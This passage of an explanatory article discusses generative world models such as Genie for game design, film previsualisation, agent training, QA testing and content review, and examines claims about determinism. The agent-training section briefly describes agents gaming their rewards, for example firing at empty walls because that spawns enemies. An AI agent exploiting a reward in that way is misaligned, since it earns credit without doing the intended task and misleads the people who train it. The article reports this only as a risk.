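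A mechanic is harder to test this way. A designer testing whether a three-metre jump feels right needs every jump to be three metres. *Google’s Genie 2 “world model” reveal leaves more questions than answers* quotes a related objection to Genie 2 from the podcaster Ryan Zhao, who thinks something has gone wrong with a design process if the idea that needs a prototype is merely that a space exists.

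Previsualisation, the rough filming of a scene to plan the real shoot, has no game rules to break. Filmmakers who tested Genie 4 entered a simulated scene and tried different cameras, lighting, dialogue and action. According to Popular AI, an extra castle tower on a second look is manageable for a filmmaker but a problem for the designer of a persistent game world. A tower that appears during a shot would ruin the take, while one that appears between shots is a nuisance because the director may want the same courtyard from another angle the next day. The director has little need to regenerate a good take, since Project Genie lets users download the video.

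### Training AI agents

Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Google DeepMind's work on training agents in simulated environments motivated its world models. Variation is useful for this training, because an agent that practises in only one kitchen may fail in another. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo adopted a modified version of Genie 3 to simulate rare driving situations, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*.

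A human player who finds a fault may laugh at it, but training makes an agent repeat whatever earns a reward, so the agent could learn habits that are useless elsewhere. In a world like GameNGen's, an agent rewarded for each kill could learn to fire at empty walls, because firing makes enemies appear. In a world like the Oasis demo, an agent rewarded for reaching new places could learn to look at the sky.

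If rooms change whenever they leave view, an agent has no reason to remember them. A task such as fetching a key and returning to a door can't teach it anything useful if the lock changes in the meantime. Determinism matters more when researchers compare two agents than during training. Both agents should face the same scenes, because one that met easier traffic could score higher without being better. Even with a fixed seed, the scenes will differ once the agents act differently.

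### Testing, disputes and review

The people who maintain a game need determinism more than its players do. Suppose a door wrongly opens in 2 per cent of attempts, and a new version of the model raises this to 4 per cent. A tester would need roughly 1,140 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Fixing the seed would not help much, because the weights have changed. Riot's engineers, by contrast, could treat a single mismatch between two replays of the same match as a fault.

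AI agents can make the attempts. An advertisement in Naavik's newsletter describes modl:QA+, a product whose agents play a game from the picture alone and report bugs. Such a tool should also work on a generated world, which has no variables to connect to. But the agent would still need to know which doors should be locked, and in a pure video model nobody has written that down.

When a player reports a fault, the developer first has to reproduce it. The full record described earlier can make this possible on the same type of hardware. Without that record, the developer may never see the fault again. A replay for spectators is much easier, because they only need a video file. But if officials want to resume a match from the minute before a fault, they have to replay the inputs or restore a saved state.

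Settling a dispute about fairness requires more than an exact replay. Suppose a player insists that a shot hit the opponent. In a conventional game, the server has a record of both positions and the rule for a hit, so the claim can be checked. An exact replay of a pure video model would only show the same miss. That could prove that nobody had tampered with the recording, but not that the miss was correct.

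Content review may be the hardest of these jobs, because the content doesn't exist until somebody plays. Video Games Chronicle reports that some of the first Project Genie worlds users shared contained copyrighted characters, and TechSpot expects companies such as Nintendo to object. Suppose one session in 10,000 shows something unacceptable. A reviewer who watches 1,000 sessions has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a million sessions would contain about 100 cases. A finished scene that the publisher can inspect before release would largely solve this problem, as would Bromberg's proposal. Determinism would not solve it, because every player makes different inputs.

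### How much of Bromberg's claim concerns determinism?

Bromberg's statement combines several complaints, and each has its own remedy.

| Bromberg's words | What they concern | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "non-deterministic" | Determinism | A fixed seed, recorded inputs, and the same hardware and software |
| Consistent behaviour across "sessions" | Persistence | Saved state |
| "production-grade game mechanics" | Rule fidelity | Rules in code |
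| "primarily editable through prompting" | The creator's control | Objects and values that a creator can change directly |

Only the first row concerns determinism in the strict sense. Determinism matters a great deal for finding bugs, for rollback and for lockstep, but most players would not notice its absence. Researchers have also come closer to solving this problem than the others, at least on a single type of machine. Many conventional games are not deterministic either, as in the earlier example of crates that tumble differently in each run.

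"Repeatable" can mean that identical inputs give identical pictures, or that every player meets the same boss with the same weaknesses. Most games need only the second kind of repeatability, which depends on fixed content, persistence and rule fidelity.

Bromberg's point about control is well supported, though control is a separate matter from determinism. The creators in Microsoft's study also wanted to change the picture directly instead of describing the change in words. Genie 4 has since added live editing, and Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that users can change the weather or introduce people and objects during play. These edits still go through text, so a designer can ask for a tougher monster but can't give it exactly 20 health. Players' control was limited too. Poniatowski noted that Project Genie's users couldn't crouch,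 climb, dodge or shoot, which would have been just as limiting in a perfectly repeatable world.

The most defensible part of the statement is the qualifier "on their own". A video model without a separate world state is currently unsuitable for competitive games, quests and long stories, mainly because it forgets facts and breaks rules. Zhang Junbo, the head of Unity China, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that the engine will become the control desk that connects models, assets, code and publishing. Some program must keep the state and apply the rules, but it need not be Unity's. Matrix-Game 4.0 and Zing-1.0 already pair a video model with an engine, and both keep generating the picture during play, unlike Bromberg's finished scenes.
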